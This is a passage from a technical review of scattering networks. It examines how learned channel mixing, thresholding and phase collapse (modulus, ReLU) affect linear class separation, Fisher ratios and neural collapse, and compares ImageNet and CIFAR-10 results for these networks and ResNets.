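Taking absolute values changes this. A normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation $s$ has an average absolute value of $s\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8s$.

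| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Means of the two values | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Means of their absolute values | 2.39, 0.80 | 0.80, 2.39 |

The Fisher ratio rises to 0.70. A linear classifier can now classify by which absolute value is larger, with an error rate of 20%, the lowest possible for any classifier on these two classes.

Zarka and colleagues use ReLUs and pair each row of $F$ with its negative. A value $u$ then produces $\rho(u)$ and $\rho(-u)$, whose sum is $|u|$ and whose difference is $u$. Because the difference recovers $u$, a linear classifier on the rectified values can reproduce any linear classifier on the original values. This step therefore never lowers the Fisher ratio or raises the error of the best linear classifier.

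How much the step helps depends on how $F$ combines the two channels before the rectifier. If $F$ computed their sum and difference, each would have the same spread in classes A and B. The means after rectification would then be equal in the two classes, and the Fisher ratio would stay at zero.

### Concentration with a threshold

For concentration, the non-linearity is two-sided soft-thresholding, $\rho_t(u)=\mathrm{sign}(u)\max(|u|-\lambda,0)$. The network computes $F^T\rho_t(Fx)$, which thresholds the frame coefficients and maps them back.

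Suppose the images of a class have 100 coefficients, with a mean of 10 for the first and 0 for the others, and noise of variance 1 in each. Thresholding at 1.5 reduces the total variance from 100 to 5.5, because most of the noise lies below the threshold, while the mean of the first coefficient falls only from 10 to 8.5. But if every coefficient had a mean of 1, the mean vector would have the same length of 10, and thresholding would shrink it to about 2. So concentration works only if the frame describes the class with a few large coefficients.

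Zarka and colleagues prove a general version for classes made of clusters. Images in cluster $k$ of class $c$ vary around a centre $\mu_{c,k}$ with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ directions. The total within-class variance is

$$\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W)=\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_M)+\sigma^2d,$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_M)$ is the spread of the cluster centres around the class mean. The sparsity condition is that the coefficients of each centre, sorted from largest to smallest, decrease like $r^{-s}$ with rank $r$, for some $s>\tfrac12$. With the threshold $\lambda=\sigma\sqrt{2\log d}$, the new within-class covariance $\overline\Sigma_W$ and class means $\overline\mu_c$ then satisfy

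$$\mathrm{Tr}(\overline\Sigma_W)\le 2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_M)+O(\sigma^{2-1/s}\log d),\qquad \|\overline\mu_c-\mu_c\|^2=O(\sigma^{2-1/s}\log d).$$

The noise term now grows with $\log d$ instead of $d$. For 1,000 dimensions, $\log d$ is about 7.

The bound does not guarantee that the spread of the cluster centres shrinks, and even allows it to double. If each pose of a dog forms its own cluster, thresholding removes the noise around each pose but does not necessarily bring the poses closer together. Zarka and colleagues also point out that the bounds are too loose to prove how much the Fisher ratio rises.

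They tested both operations with a single learned frame on image patches, followed by a linear classifier.

| Input to the linear classifier | MNIST error (%) | CIFAR-10 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 7.4 | 60.5 |
| Frame + absolute value | 1.3 | 28.1 |
| Frame + soft-thresholding | 1.4 | 34.8 |
| Frame + ReLU with a threshold | 1.3 | 26.5 |
| Fixed scattering | 0.8 | 27.7 |

On MNIST the choice of non-linearity hardly matters, because the digits are centred and their class means already look like different digits. In CIFAR-10, objects appear anywhere in the image, so the class means are nearly uniform and differ mainly in colour. A non-linearity that only concentrates does worse there, as the theory predicts. A ReLU with a threshold can both separate and concentrate, and it does best.

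None of these networks learns the constants inside its non-linearities. A formula sets the thresholds from the dimensions of the frame. In principle, this restriction can limit accuracy. Zarka and colleagues construct a problem on which such a network with one hidden layer gets at least a quarter of inputs wrong, however wide it is. The class in that problem depends on the input's distance from the origin and alternates as the distance grows. The restriction did little harm on images. Comparable published networks with learned constants had errors of 1.6% on MNIST and 25% on CIFAR-10.

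### From a fixed tree to a learned scattering network

The deep networks repeat these operations at each scale. One wavelet step turns every channel into 33, made up of one blurred copy and 32 oriented channels (eight directions with four phases each). The network applies a ReLU to the oriented channels and keeps every second position horizontally and vertically. Six such steps would produce over a billion channels per colour, so the network has to reduce their number after every step.

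The fixed scattering tree does this by rule. It averages over the four phases and drops every path with more than two oriented wavelets. The first learned network replaces the rule with a trained matrix $P_j$ at each scale $j$:

$$x_j=P_j\,B\,\rho(F_w\,x_{j-1}).$$

Here $F_w$ contains the fixed wavelets and $B$ standardises each channel. The rows of $P_j$ are perpendicular and of length one, so it is a *projection* onto a smaller number of channel combinations. The second learned network adds a concentration step after each projection, with a trained frame $F_j$ that also acts only across channels:

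$$x_j=F_j^T\rho_t\big(F_j\,P_j\,B\,\rho(F_w\,x_{j-1})\big).$$

All the networks below end in a linear classifier. The CIFAR-10 figure in the last row is for ResNet-20.

| Network | ImageNet top-1 error (%) | ImageNet top-5 error (%) | CIFAR-10 error (%) | Weights on ImageNet (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scattering tree | 73.0 | 54.1 | 27.7 | 25.9 |
| Learned projections | 42.3 | 20.5 | 12.8 | 27.6 |
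| Projections + soft-thresholding | 31.4 | 11.6 | 8.0 | 31.2 |
| Projections + ReLU with a threshold | 29.7 | 10.7 | 7.6 | 31.2 |
| ResNet | 30.2 | 10.9 | 8.8 | 11.7 |

The fixed tree's top-1 error is 42.8 points higher than ResNet-18's. Learned projections remove 30.7 points, or 72% of this gap. Concentration with soft-thresholding removes another 10.9 points (25%), which leaves the network 1.2 points behind ResNet-18. With the thresholded ReLU instead, concentration removes 12.6 points (29%), which puts the network half a point ahead.

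A projection is linear, so it cannot raise the Fisher ratio by itself. It must help by changing the input to the next wavelets and rectifier. In the two-channel example, the rectifier helped only if $F$ measured the right combinations. The learned projection may also discard less of the useful information than the fixed rule does.

### What else changes between the networks

The full 30.7 points cannot be attributed to learning the projections, because the fixed tree and the learned network differ in several other ways. The appendix to Zarka and colleagues' paper gives the settings.

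| | Fixed tree | Learned projections |
|---|---|---|
| Scales on ImageNet | 4 | 6 |
| Scales on CIFAR-10 | 3 | 4 |
| Most oriented wavelets on any path (ImageNet) | 2 | 6 |
| Phase | averaged out | available to the projection |
| Vector length at each position rescaled | once, at the end | after every scale |
| Trained channel mixing | one projection to 512 channels, at the end | at every scale |

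The fixed tree is therefore shallower, and it is not entirely fixed. The two networks also distribute their weights differently, which can't be seen from the totals. The tree has 25.9 million weights, with about 25 million in the classifier and under a million in its single projection. In the learned network, the channel counts after the six scales are 64, 128, 256, 512, 512 and 512, so the projections have about 23 million weights and the classifier has fewer than 5 million.

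Zarka and colleagues do not report results for a six-scale network with random projections, which would show how much the extra scales and non-linearities contribute without learning. Other results suggest the contribution is small. On Caltech-101 and Caltech-256, a third layer of fixed wavelets did not reduce scattering's errors, and in Passi and colleagues' wavelet network, accuracy dropped sharply when the frozen early layers mixed channels at random. Learning probably accounts for most of the 30.7 points, but its exact share can't be calculated from these experiments because they used other image sets.

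Adding the concentration step gives a cleaner comparison, because the scales and the channel counts after each projection stay the same. But it also doubles the layers from 6 to 12 and adds 3.6 million trained weights, so six extra layers of another kind might have helped as much. Guth, Zarka and Mallat later matched ResNet-18 without any thresholding.

The shares also depend on the order of the steps. A single learned dictionary, which is also a thresholding step, raised top-1 accuracy by 25.5 points when added to fixed scattering with a linear classifier. This is about twice what concentration adds after the projections. The gains from the two kinds of learning partly overlap, so the 72% and 25% apply only to one route from scattering to ResNet-18.

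The final network also has 2.7 times as many weights as ResNet-18, even though it has fewer layers and does not learn its spatial filters. The extra weights are in its projections, which are large because the wavelets multiply the number of channels by 33 before each one.

### Fisher ratios and neural collapse

On ImageNet, the Fisher ratio rises from 2.0 for the fixed tree to 18 with learned projections and 51 with soft-thresholding. The thresholded ReLU gives a lower ratio, 44, but a more accurate network, so the ratio is only a rough guide to accuracy. Zarka and colleagues computed it across channels only, treating each position as a separate sample, because estimates are unstable when a representation has many entries.

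They measured the ratio after every layer on CIFAR-10 training images. Odd layers apply wavelets, a ReLU and a projection, and even layers apply concentration with a thresholded ReLU.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher ratio | 1.8 | 11 | 13 | 11 | 15 | 15 | 22 | 25 | 40 |

The first wavelet layer multiplies the ratio by six. After that, the wavelet layers together leave it almost unchanged, and the concentration layers multiply it by 3.8. The later wavelets are still useful because they bring in information from a wider part of the image, which the concentration layers need.

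This growth resembles *neural collapse*, which Papyan, Han and Donoho observed in ordinary networks in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). They continued training after the networks classified every training image correctly. As the variation within each class vanished, the class means became equally long and equally far apart, the classifier's weights lined up with them, and the classifier came to choose the class with the nearest mean.

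Collapse on the training set does not guarantee good accuracy on new images. Han (2022), in *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks*, reports that test images collapse too, but much more slowly. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) instead reports that test data fail to collapse for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and that in several settings more collapse on the training set went with worse test performance. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) proves that the variance on training images differs from the variance on all possible images by at most order $1/\sqrt{n}$, for $n$ training images per class. Other things equal, that bound is about twice as large for ImageNet, with 1,300 images per class, as for CIFAR-10, with 5,000.

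Collapse also depends on how the network is trained. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) trained small networks with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The networks classified every training image correctly after 10 passes through the data, but the ratio of within-class to between-class variance was still above 0.076 after 600 passes. Rupa had to switch to a squared-error loss to bring it below 0.01. Many of the theoretical results Rupa reviews prove that collapse is the best possible solution if each image's features can take any values. Such a model doesn't use the images themselves, so it can't explain why wavelets need learned mixing to reach collapse.

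That variance ratio, the standard measure of collapse, can improve without making classification easier. Suppose two class means lie at −1 and 1 on one axis, with a within-class variance of 1 along that axis and 9 along a second, unrelated one. The within-class variance is 10 times the between-class variance. Deleting the second axis reduces the variance ratio from 10 to 1 but leaves the Fisher ratio at 1, because a linear classifier would already have ignored that axis. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) derives a geometric layer-by-layer fall in the variance ratio for networks with no non-linearity. This fall cannot come with a rise in the Fisher ratio, because Zarka and colleagues prove that a linear layer can never raise it.

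*Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) tracked fully connected networks with six hidden layers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The variance ratio fell with depth and with training, but a topology-based measure of within-class variability rose. The term "concentration" therefore describes the change in variances well, but describes the whole distribution of each class less reliably.

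### Whether learning is needed at every scale

Zarka and colleagues conclude that separation and concentration have to be learned at each scale, not only at the output of the largest. They base this on earlier networks that applied 1×1 convolutions and a large MLP on top of a complete scattering tree. Those networks had a top-5 error of about 20%, nearly twice that of their own network.

This conclusion is too broad. Oyallon and colleagues' 10-layer hybrid learns nothing at the first three scales, yet its top-5 error is 11.4%, within one percentage point of the learned scattering network's. But its learned layers include spatial filters and continue to coarser scales. Together, the two results suggest that a network does not need learning at the finest scales if learned mixing alternates with spatial filtering later.

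In *Visualizing and Improving Scattering Networks*, Cotter and Kingsbury (2017) reconstructed the patterns to which each scattering channel responds most strongly. Second-order channels responded to ripples and checkerboards, while the early layers of VGG, a trained network, also responded to corners, crosses and curves. Cotter and Kingsbury suggested that this difference might be a source of the accuracy gap, but did not test the idea on a classification task.

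Two years later, in *A Learnable ScatterNet*, Cotter and Kingsbury (2019) added trained channel mixing to both scattering layers of a hybrid network. They kept the scales the same and increased the number of weights only from 2.6 to 2.7 million, so this comparison isolates the effect of mixing much better. Accuracy rose from 89.4% to 91.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 67.0% to 70.7% on CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64×64 images, a deeper version rose from 58.1% to 59.6%. These gains are small next to 30.7 points, probably because each network had at least four ordinary convolutional layers after the scattering stage, which could make up for most of the loss from fixed mixing.

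Training can also adjust the wavelets themselves. *Parametric Scattering Networks* (2021) describes a scattering transform that learns each wavelet's width, frequency, orientation and aspect ratio. With a linear classifier on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 65.6% to 69.6%. Training every pixel of the filters instead gave only 64.5%. Most of the gain did not require labels, since tuning the wavelets to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image reached 68.5%. By comparison, learned projections raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 14.9 points, although part of that may come from the additional scale.

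Zarka and colleagues explain that a projection can remove the directions in which small deformations move the scattering coefficients, if those directions do not help distinguish the classes. But they do not show which directions the trained matrices remove, and they call the mathematical properties of these matrices a major open issue. They write that without understanding these properties, one cannot say which classification problems such networks can solve, or prove how much the Fisher ratio must grow from layer to layer.

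## Removing phase or enforcing sparsity: which non-linearity separates the classes

The most accurate learned scattering network uses a ReLU with a threshold, which sets small coefficients to zero and treats positive and negative coefficients differently. Researchers have used each of these effects to explain the accuracy of deep networks. According to the sparsity explanation, networks gain accuracy by discarding small coefficients, which are mostly clutter. The phase-collapse explanation is that they gain it by discarding the sign of a real coefficient or the phase of a complex one, and with it the exact position of a pattern.

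A ReLU with a threshold $b\ge0$ is an equal mixture of the two operations:

$$\max(z-b,0)=\tfrac12\max(|z|-b,0)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sign}(z)\max(|z|-b,0).$$

The sum adds an absolute value with a dead zone, which ignores the sign of $z$, to a soft threshold, which keeps it. With $b=1$, the input 3 gives 1 + 1 = 2 and the input −3 gives 1 − 1 = 0. An ordinary trained network could therefore rely on either term. Guth and colleagues built networks that can use only one of them.

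### Why shift-invariant classes have zero-mean coefficients

A class is invariant to shifts if its patterns are equally likely to appear at any position. Textures are the clearest case, and Zhang and colleagues model them this way. The average image of such a class is uniform, so its wavelet coefficients average to zero and a linear classifier cannot use them.

Soft-thresholding a complex coefficient shortens it by $b$ and leaves its phase alone:

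$$\rho_b(z)=\max(|z|-b,0)\,e^{i\varphi},\qquad z=|z|e^{i\varphi}.$$

A shift of half a wavelength changes the phase by 180°, which reverses the sign of the coefficient, with or without thresholding. Shifting does not change the statistics of the class, so the mean coefficient must be the same before and after the shift. The mean therefore equals its own negative, so it must be zero.

For example, suppose class A contains the wave from the earlier shift example, whose coefficient is $3+4i$, $4-3i$, $-3-4i$ or $-4+3i$, depending on its position. Class B contains the same wave at half the strength.

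| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean coefficient | 0 | 0 |
| Mean after soft-thresholding at 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ReLU of the real part | 1.75 | 0.88 |
| Mean modulus | 5 | 2.5 |

The modulus separates the classes and removes the variation within each, since it is 5 for every image of class A. A single ReLU also separates the class means, but its output still varies between 0 and 4 within class A.

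The mean after thresholding is only approximately zero, because a shift changes the phases of all the frequencies that pass through a wavelet by nearly the same angle. In an image of bright dots scattered on a dark background, the coefficients that exceed a high threshold are those where the wavelet's central crest lies on a dot, so they have similar phases and their mean isn't zero. Photographs also aren't fully invariant to shifts. The argument therefore predicts that thresholding will do much worse than the modulus, but not that it will fail completely.

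### How ReLUs compute a modulus

The scattering transform for ImageNet already used ReLUs on four phase-shifted filters in place of a first-order modulus. An exact formula explains why this works. Let $\psi_\alpha$ be the real part of $e^{-i\alpha}\psi$, which is the wavelet's wave moved along by the angle $\alpha$. If the complex coefficient has phase $\varphi$, this real filter gives $|x\star\psi|\cos(\varphi-\alpha)$. Guth and colleagues show that

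$$|x\star\psi|=\frac12\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\max(x\star\psi_\alpha,0)\,d\alpha.$$

The ReLU keeps only the positive half of the cosine. The area under that half is 2 wherever the cosine starts, so the integral does not depend on the phase.

With only four filters, a coefficient $z=a+ib$ gives the sum $|a|+|b|$, which lies between $|z|$ and $1.41|z|$. For a coefficient of modulus 5, the sum is 5 at a phase of 0° and 7.07 at 45°. With eight filters, the largest sum would exceed the smallest by only 8%.

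Trained networks learn filters that differ mainly in phase. *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units* (Shang, Sohn and colleagues, 2016) matched each filter in AlexNet with the filter most opposite to it. In the first layer, most filters had a match that was nearly their negative, which was far more common than among random filters. The effect faded in deeper layers.

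Guth and colleagues take these pairs as a sign that real networks may collapse phases, but Shang and colleagues think the network learns the second filter to recover the negative responses that a ReLU discards. If the next layer collapsed phase by computing an absolute value, it would give both members of a pair the same weights, and the correlation between those weights would be 1. In a network that Shang and colleagues built with explicit pairs and trained on ImageNet, the average correlation was between 0.13 and 0.46 in the first seven layers, so the network did not simply compute absolute values.

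### A network with modulus non-linearities and no thresholds

To find out whether phase collapse is enough, Guth and colleagues removed all thresholds and biases from the learned scattering network. Each layer mixes the channels with a learned matrix $P_j$, applies fixed wavelets $W$, and takes the modulus:

$$x_{j+1}=|W P_j x_j|.$$

On ImageNet the network has 11 such layers, followed by a linear classifier. It halves the resolution at every other layer, which gives two wavelet scales per doubling of size.

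A second version adds a *skip connection*, which passes the complex coefficients to the next layer alongside their moduli:

$$x_{j+1}=\big[\,|W P_j x_j|,\;W P_j x_j\,\big].$$

The next matrix can then use the moduli, the unchanged coefficients, or a combination of the two.

| Network | ImageNet top-1 error (%) | ImageNet top-5 error (%) | CIFAR-10 error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scattering | 73.0 | 54.1 | 27.7 |
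| Learned mixing + modulus | 35.9 | 15.2 | 11.7 |
| Learned mixing + modulus + skip connection | 30.1 | 11.0 | 7.7 |
| ResNet-18 (ImageNet) or ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | 30.2 | 10.9 | 8.8 |

With the skip connection, the network matches ResNet-18 on ImageNet without learned spatial filters, biases or thresholds. The earlier learned scattering network needed thresholding to reach this accuracy, and without it had a top-1 error of 42.3%. That version had six scales, so the additional layers here may partly compensate for the lack of thresholding.

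The skip connection lowers the ImageNet error by 5.8 points, so discarding every phase is not optimal. Guth and colleagues explain that classes are usually invariant to small shifts but not to large ones. The sky is normally at the top of a photograph, and subjects tend to be centred. At coarse scales, phase encodes roughly where things are, which a classifier can use. *Phase Harmonic Correlations and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) also notes that phase contains a lot of information, since scrambling the signs of an image's wavelet coefficients destroys its geometric structure.

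The skip connection also allows several wavelets to act in a row with no modulus between them. Together they form filters that cover a larger area and select a narrower band of frequencies. The modulus of such a filter's output is stable to larger shifts.

But the skip connection also doubles the number of inputs to each $P_j$, which raises the number of weights on ImageNet from 36.0 to 62.8 million. Some of the 5.8 points may come from the larger size. ResNet-18 has far fewer weights than either version. On CIFAR-10 the network has 83.1 million weights against 0.27 million for ResNet-20, so its 1.1-point lead there means little.

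Guth and colleagues call the modulus the network's only non-linearity, but strictly speaking the normalization after each $P_j$ is also non-linear. It divides the channel values at each position by their norm. Because this scales all channels at a position by the same factor, it cannot act as a threshold, which would remove small coefficients and keep large ones.

### Replacing the modulus with functions that keep the phase

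The opposite test keeps the architecture and replaces the modulus with a function that changes only the amplitude. On CIFAR-10, Guth and colleagues tried soft-thresholding, with a threshold learned for each channel, and three smoother functions. Two of these, the hyperbolic tangent and the soft-sign, $|z|/(1+|z|)$, compress large amplitudes. The third is a sigmoid with a learned slope and offset.

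| Non-linearity | CIFAR-10 error without skip (%) | CIFAR-10 error with skip (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Modulus | 11.7 | 7.7 |
| Soft-thresholding | 36.7 | 22.5 |
| Hyperbolic tangent | 40.7 | 19.2 |
| Sigmoid | 38.5 | 17.0 |
| Soft-sign | 39.9 | 19.5 |

Without the skip connection, all four phase-preserving networks did worse than fixed scattering, which takes moduli and has an error of 27.7%. With the skip connection, the phase-preserving networks made 2.2 to 2.9 times as many errors as the modulus network.

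Soft-thresholding is the only one of the four functions that produces exact zeros. It performed best without the skip connection and worst with it, so sparsity gave no consistent advantage even among functions that keep the phase.

### The same comparison in ResNet-18

These results might depend on the wavelets, which come in complex pairs designed to be used with a modulus. Guth and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on ImageNet with an ordinary ResNet-18, which learns real spatial filters. They removed its biases and replaced the ReLU with other functions. The absolute value is the equivalent of the modulus here, because real numbers have a sign instead of a phase.

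| ResNet-18 on ImageNet | Top-1 error (%) | Top-5 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, with biases (standard) | 30.2 | 10.9 |
| ReLU, no biases | 32.6 | 12.3 |
| Absolute value, no biases | 35.3 | 13.9 |
| Hyperbolic tangent, no biases | 44.6 | 22.4 |
| Soft-sign, no biases | 49.3 | 24.2 |
| Soft-thresholding, no biases | 50.0 | 25.7 |

The functions that keep the sign are again much worse, with soft-thresholding 14.7 points behind the absolute value. Guth and colleagues describe the errors of the bias-free ReLU and the absolute value as comparable to the standard network's, but the absolute value is 5.1 points behind that network. The absolute value discards the sign information that the ReLU partly keeps, so this gap fits with the improvement from the skip connection.

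Removing the biases puts the sign-preserving functions at a disadvantage. If every operation in a network preserves sign and there are no biases, reversing the sign of every input value reverses the part of each class score that depends on the image. An image and its negative therefore get opposite evidence for each class, so the network cannot use the same outline to recognize both a dark bird on a bright sky and a bright bird on a dark forest. Biases remove this restriction by allowing functions such as $\tanh(u+1)-\tanh(u-1)$, which has the same value for $u$ and $-u$. The experiment is good evidence that a network must be able to discard the sign, but it doesn't show that a network with hyperbolic tangents and biases would do as badly.

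The comparison may also understate how much accuracy a network loses by keeping the sign. A standard ResNet-18 has a *max-pooling* step after its first layer, which keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and Guth and colleagues do not mention removing it. Max pooling does not preserve sign. *On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps* (2022) analyses how closely max pooling on real oriented filters approximates the modulus of complex ones. As a wave moves past, the real parts of the four coefficients in the earlier example are 3, 4, −3 and −4. Their maximum is 4, close to the modulus of 5. So even the networks with sign-preserving functions may collapse phases once.

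The trained ResNet-18 with soft-thresholding classifies 50% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 27% for fixed scattering and a linear classifier. The trained network does better even though its non-linearity is less suitable than the one used in scattering.

### Why a second thresholding gains little

Thresholding can reduce the variation within a class when the class means already differ, as it does in the concentration step. But two theorems by Guth and colleagues suggest that a deep network would not gain from many thresholdings, even if one helps.

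Let $X$ be a random vector with $d$ complex entries, and let $D$ be a unitary matrix, meaning a change of coordinates that preserves lengths. Write $\varphi(DX)$ for the phases of the new coefficients, $|DX|$ for their moduli, and $\|DX\|_1$ for the sum of the moduli, which is small when the coefficients are sparse. The entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable a random quantity is. The first theorem states that

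$$H\big(\varphi(DX)\,\big|\,|DX|\big)\ge H(X)-d-2d\log\Big(\tfrac1d\,\mathbb E\,\|DX\|_1\Big).$$

The left side is how unpredictable the phases are once the moduli are known. The right side grows as the code gets sparser. A change of coordinates cannot alter the total randomness, and if most moduli are close to zero, they can't account for much of it, so the rest has to be in the phases.

The other theorem concerns the extreme case, in which the phases of a thresholded code $Y$ are completely random and independent of the moduli. For any further unitary matrix $D'$,

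$$\mathbb E\,\|D'Y\|_1\ge C_d\,\mathbb E\,\|Y\|_1.$$

Numerical tests suggest that $C_d$ is about 0.886 whatever the dimension. If so, no change of coordinates can reduce the sum of the moduli by more than about 11%. That leaves little contrast between the large coefficients a second thresholding would keep and the small ones it would discard.

For example, suppose two coefficients each have modulus 1, so that their moduli total 2, and $D'$ computes their sum and their difference, each divided by $\sqrt2$. If the two phases are always equal, the difference is zero and the sum has modulus 1.41, so the code is sparser and the total modulus is 29% lower. If the phases are random and independent, the total modulus averages 1.80, only 10% lower. The structure that a second sparse code could exploit is in the relation between the phases, which is lost when they are random.

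A modulus between the two steps removes the random phases and leaves the pattern of amplitudes, which the next layer can sparsify again. The earlier learned scattering network alternated soft-thresholding with wavelets and ReLUs, which partly collapse the phases. This explains why thresholding could help that network at every scale.

A comparison on CIFAR-10 agrees with the theory. Zarka and colleagues reached an error of 34.8% with one learned frame and one soft-thresholding step. A network with eight wavelet layers and soft-thresholding at each reached 36.7%, so the added depth brought no gain. With absolute values, one learned frame reached 28.1%, while eight layers with moduli reached 11.7%. The networks also differ in other ways, so this is only a rough check.

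Guth and colleagues present the theorems as qualitative explanations. The theorems cover square unitary matrices, while the sparse dictionary for ImageNet had many more atoms than dimensions. They bound a measure of sparsity, not classification error. They also depend on complex phases. If two real coefficients are 1 or −1 at random, their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are always one zero and one coefficient of size 1.41. The total of the absolute values therefore falls by 29% even though the signs are random, so the argument is weaker for a network with real filters, such as ResNet-18.

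### What repeated moduli add

Repeating the modulus creates new class means at each layer. For a shift-invariant class, a linear classifier can do no better than average the moduli over the image. This average distinguishes signals with the same energy but different sparsity. For example, one coefficient of 4 with three zeros and four coefficients of 2 both have an energy of 16, but their average moduli are 1 and 2. If two classes have the same average moduli at one layer, the next layer may still separate them, as second-order scattering coefficients do. The learned network also mixes the channels before filtering them and taking the modulus. Guth and colleagues argue that training chooses the mixing weights so that the filtered combinations differ in sparsity between classes, and that the network therefore measures sparsity without enforcing it.

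*Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) reaches a similar view by analyzing the squared modulus. If a filter passes $R$ frequencies, the squared modulus of its output can contain up to $2R-1$ frequencies, or five when $R=3$. The signals then occupy a higher-dimensional space, which gives a linear classifier more ways to separate them. A filter that passes only one frequency produces no such increase in dimension. The paper calls its formula more challenging to evaluate for networks with more than one layer.

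### Sparse-coding networks that performed well

If sparsity is not the mechanism, something else must explain the success of networks based on sparse codes, such as the sparse dictionary network of Zarka and colleagues, which beat AlexNet on ImageNet. Guth and colleagues argue that such networks also removed signs. Several, including Zarka and colleagues' network, used a ReLU to keep the coefficients nonnegative, and others had separate ReLU or modulus layers. The gain may therefore have come from removing the sign, with sparsity as a side effect.

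This reply is plausible and fits the earlier finding that the dictionary network became more accurate when its output stopped being a true sparse code. But Guth and colleagues did not test it on these networks. A direct test would allow negative coefficients in the dictionary network, remove its other rectifiers, and measure the loss.

A later network comes closer to settling this question. In *Revisiting Sparse Convolutional Model for Visual Recognition*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2022) replaced convolutions in a ResNet with layers that compute sparse codes, which can have either sign. The network performs about as well as a standard ResNet on ImageNet. This doesn't settle the question, because the network keeps the ResNet's ordinary non-linear layers, which can remove the signs afterwards. The sparse codes did make the network more robust to noisy images when the sparsity penalty was raised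 at test time.

### Evidence from other networks

Several groups had compared similar non-linearities before 2021, for other reasons. In 2009, Jarrett and colleagues tested networks of one or two layers, and the lecture slides *Computer vision* reproduce their results. The networks applied a hyperbolic tangent to the filter outputs, followed by average pooling. On Caltech-101, a fully trained two-layer network reached 32.0% accuracy. Inserting an absolute value before the pooling raised this to 60.5%. They called rectification the single most important factor in performance, explaining that positive and negative outputs otherwise cancel in the average. Max pooling largely removed the need for rectification.

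The effect shrank with more training data. On NORB, a set of photographs of objects in five categories, the same group trained on up to 4,860 images per class. With the full set, the error was 5.6% with absolute values and contrast normalisation and 6.9% with neither, so training had made up for most of the difference. NORB is a much simpler task than ImageNet, but the result suggests that rectification is not indispensable on every dataset.

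*Deep Complex Networks* (2017) describes residual networks with learned complex filters and compares several non-linearities. One, modReLU, thresholds the modulus and keeps the phase. Another applies a ReLU separately to the real and imaginary parts, which changes the phase.

| Non-linearity | CIFAR-10 error (%) | CIFAR-100 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| modReLU (keeps the phase) | 22.5–23.6 | 48.1–50.6 |
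| ReLU on real and imaginary parts | 5.6–6.7 | 26.4–28.6 |

The phase-preserving networks did far worse, even though they had more weights (about 2.5 million, compared with 1.7 million for the others). Their CIFAR-10 error is close to the 22.5% that Guth and colleagues later found for soft-thresholding with skip connections. The paper suggests that image networks "might need to drop some phase information". The result strongly supports the idea that a non-linearity must act on the phase, because the filters were learned and the experiment had a different purpose. But the better non-linearity also keeps part of the phase, so the result doesn't favour the modulus in particular.

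Shang and colleagues tested absolute values against a ReLU baseline on ImageNet, in a network of convolutional layers. They also tested a *concatenated ReLU*, which outputs both $\max(z,0)$ and $\max(-z,0)$.

| Layers changed | Absolute value, top-1 error (%) | Concatenated ReLU, top-1 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ReLU baseline) | 41.8 | 41.8 |
| 1–4 | 41.1 | 39.8 |
| 1–7 | 42.4 | 40.0 |
| 1–9 | 43.3 | 40.2 |

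Absolute values helped slightly in the early layers and hurt when extended to deeper ones. Shang and colleagues concluded that the modulus alone is not enough for the best networks. Their results agree with those of Guth and colleagues, although this conclusion seems to contradict them. The two outputs of a concatenated ReLU add up to $|z|$ and differ by $z$, so they contain the same information as the modulus and the coefficient together. Concatenated ReLU is therefore the real-valued equivalent of the skip connection used by Guth and colleagues. In both studies, discarding the sign or phase everywhere works fairly well, but keeping the original coefficient alongside the modulus works better.

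Leterme, Polisano and colleagues later replaced max pooling with a true modulus in *From CNNs to Shift-Invariant Twin Models Based on Complex Wavelets* (2022). They fixed about half of the first-layer filters in AlexNet, and 24 of 64 in ResNet-34, as wavelets. For these channels, they compared real filters followed by max pooling with complex filters followed by a modulus. On ImageNet, the modulus lowered the top-1 error from 44.9% to 44.3% in AlexNet and from 27.4% to 27.2% in ResNet-34. It also made AlexNet's predictions change less often when the image shifted by a few pixels. The gains are small, as one would expect if max pooling already approximates a modulus. The experiment changed only the first layer, so it doesn't show what effect a modulus would have deeper in the network.

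### Is phase collapse necessary and sufficient?

Guth and colleagues conclude that phase collapse is "both necessary and sufficient to linearly separate classes on complex image datasets". Their conference poster also includes the narrower claim that phase collapse is necessary and sufficient to reach ResNet-18 accuracy on ImageNet.

Removing phase is enough to match ResNet-18 only in combination with other components. The network that does so also has learned channel mixing, 11 wavelet layers, normalisation and a skip connection that lets phases through. With the modulus alone and no skip connection, it falls 5.7 points short. The experiments also do not show that the same design could approach the best current models.

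The evidence that removing phase is necessary consists of tests of the phase-preserving functions that researchers have tried. All of them did badly on CIFAR-10 and in the bias-free ResNet-18 on ImageNet, and the complex residual networks add an independent case. Guth and colleagues did not run the phase-preserving versions of their wavelet network on ImageNet. The experiments best support a weaker requirement, that some operation in the network must be able to discard sign or phase. A ReLU, an absolute value, a modulus and max pooling all meet it.

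The modulus is also not why learned networks beat fixed scattering, since both use it. Fixed scattering collapses phases at each of its wavelet layers and still has a top-1 error of 73.0%. Learned channel mixing and greater depth reduce the error to 35.9% with the same non-linearity. The constants inside the non-linearities matter much less. The wavelet network matches ResNet-18 without learning any of them, and removing the biases from ResNet-18 raises its error by 2.4 points.

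## Whether spatial filters need to be learned

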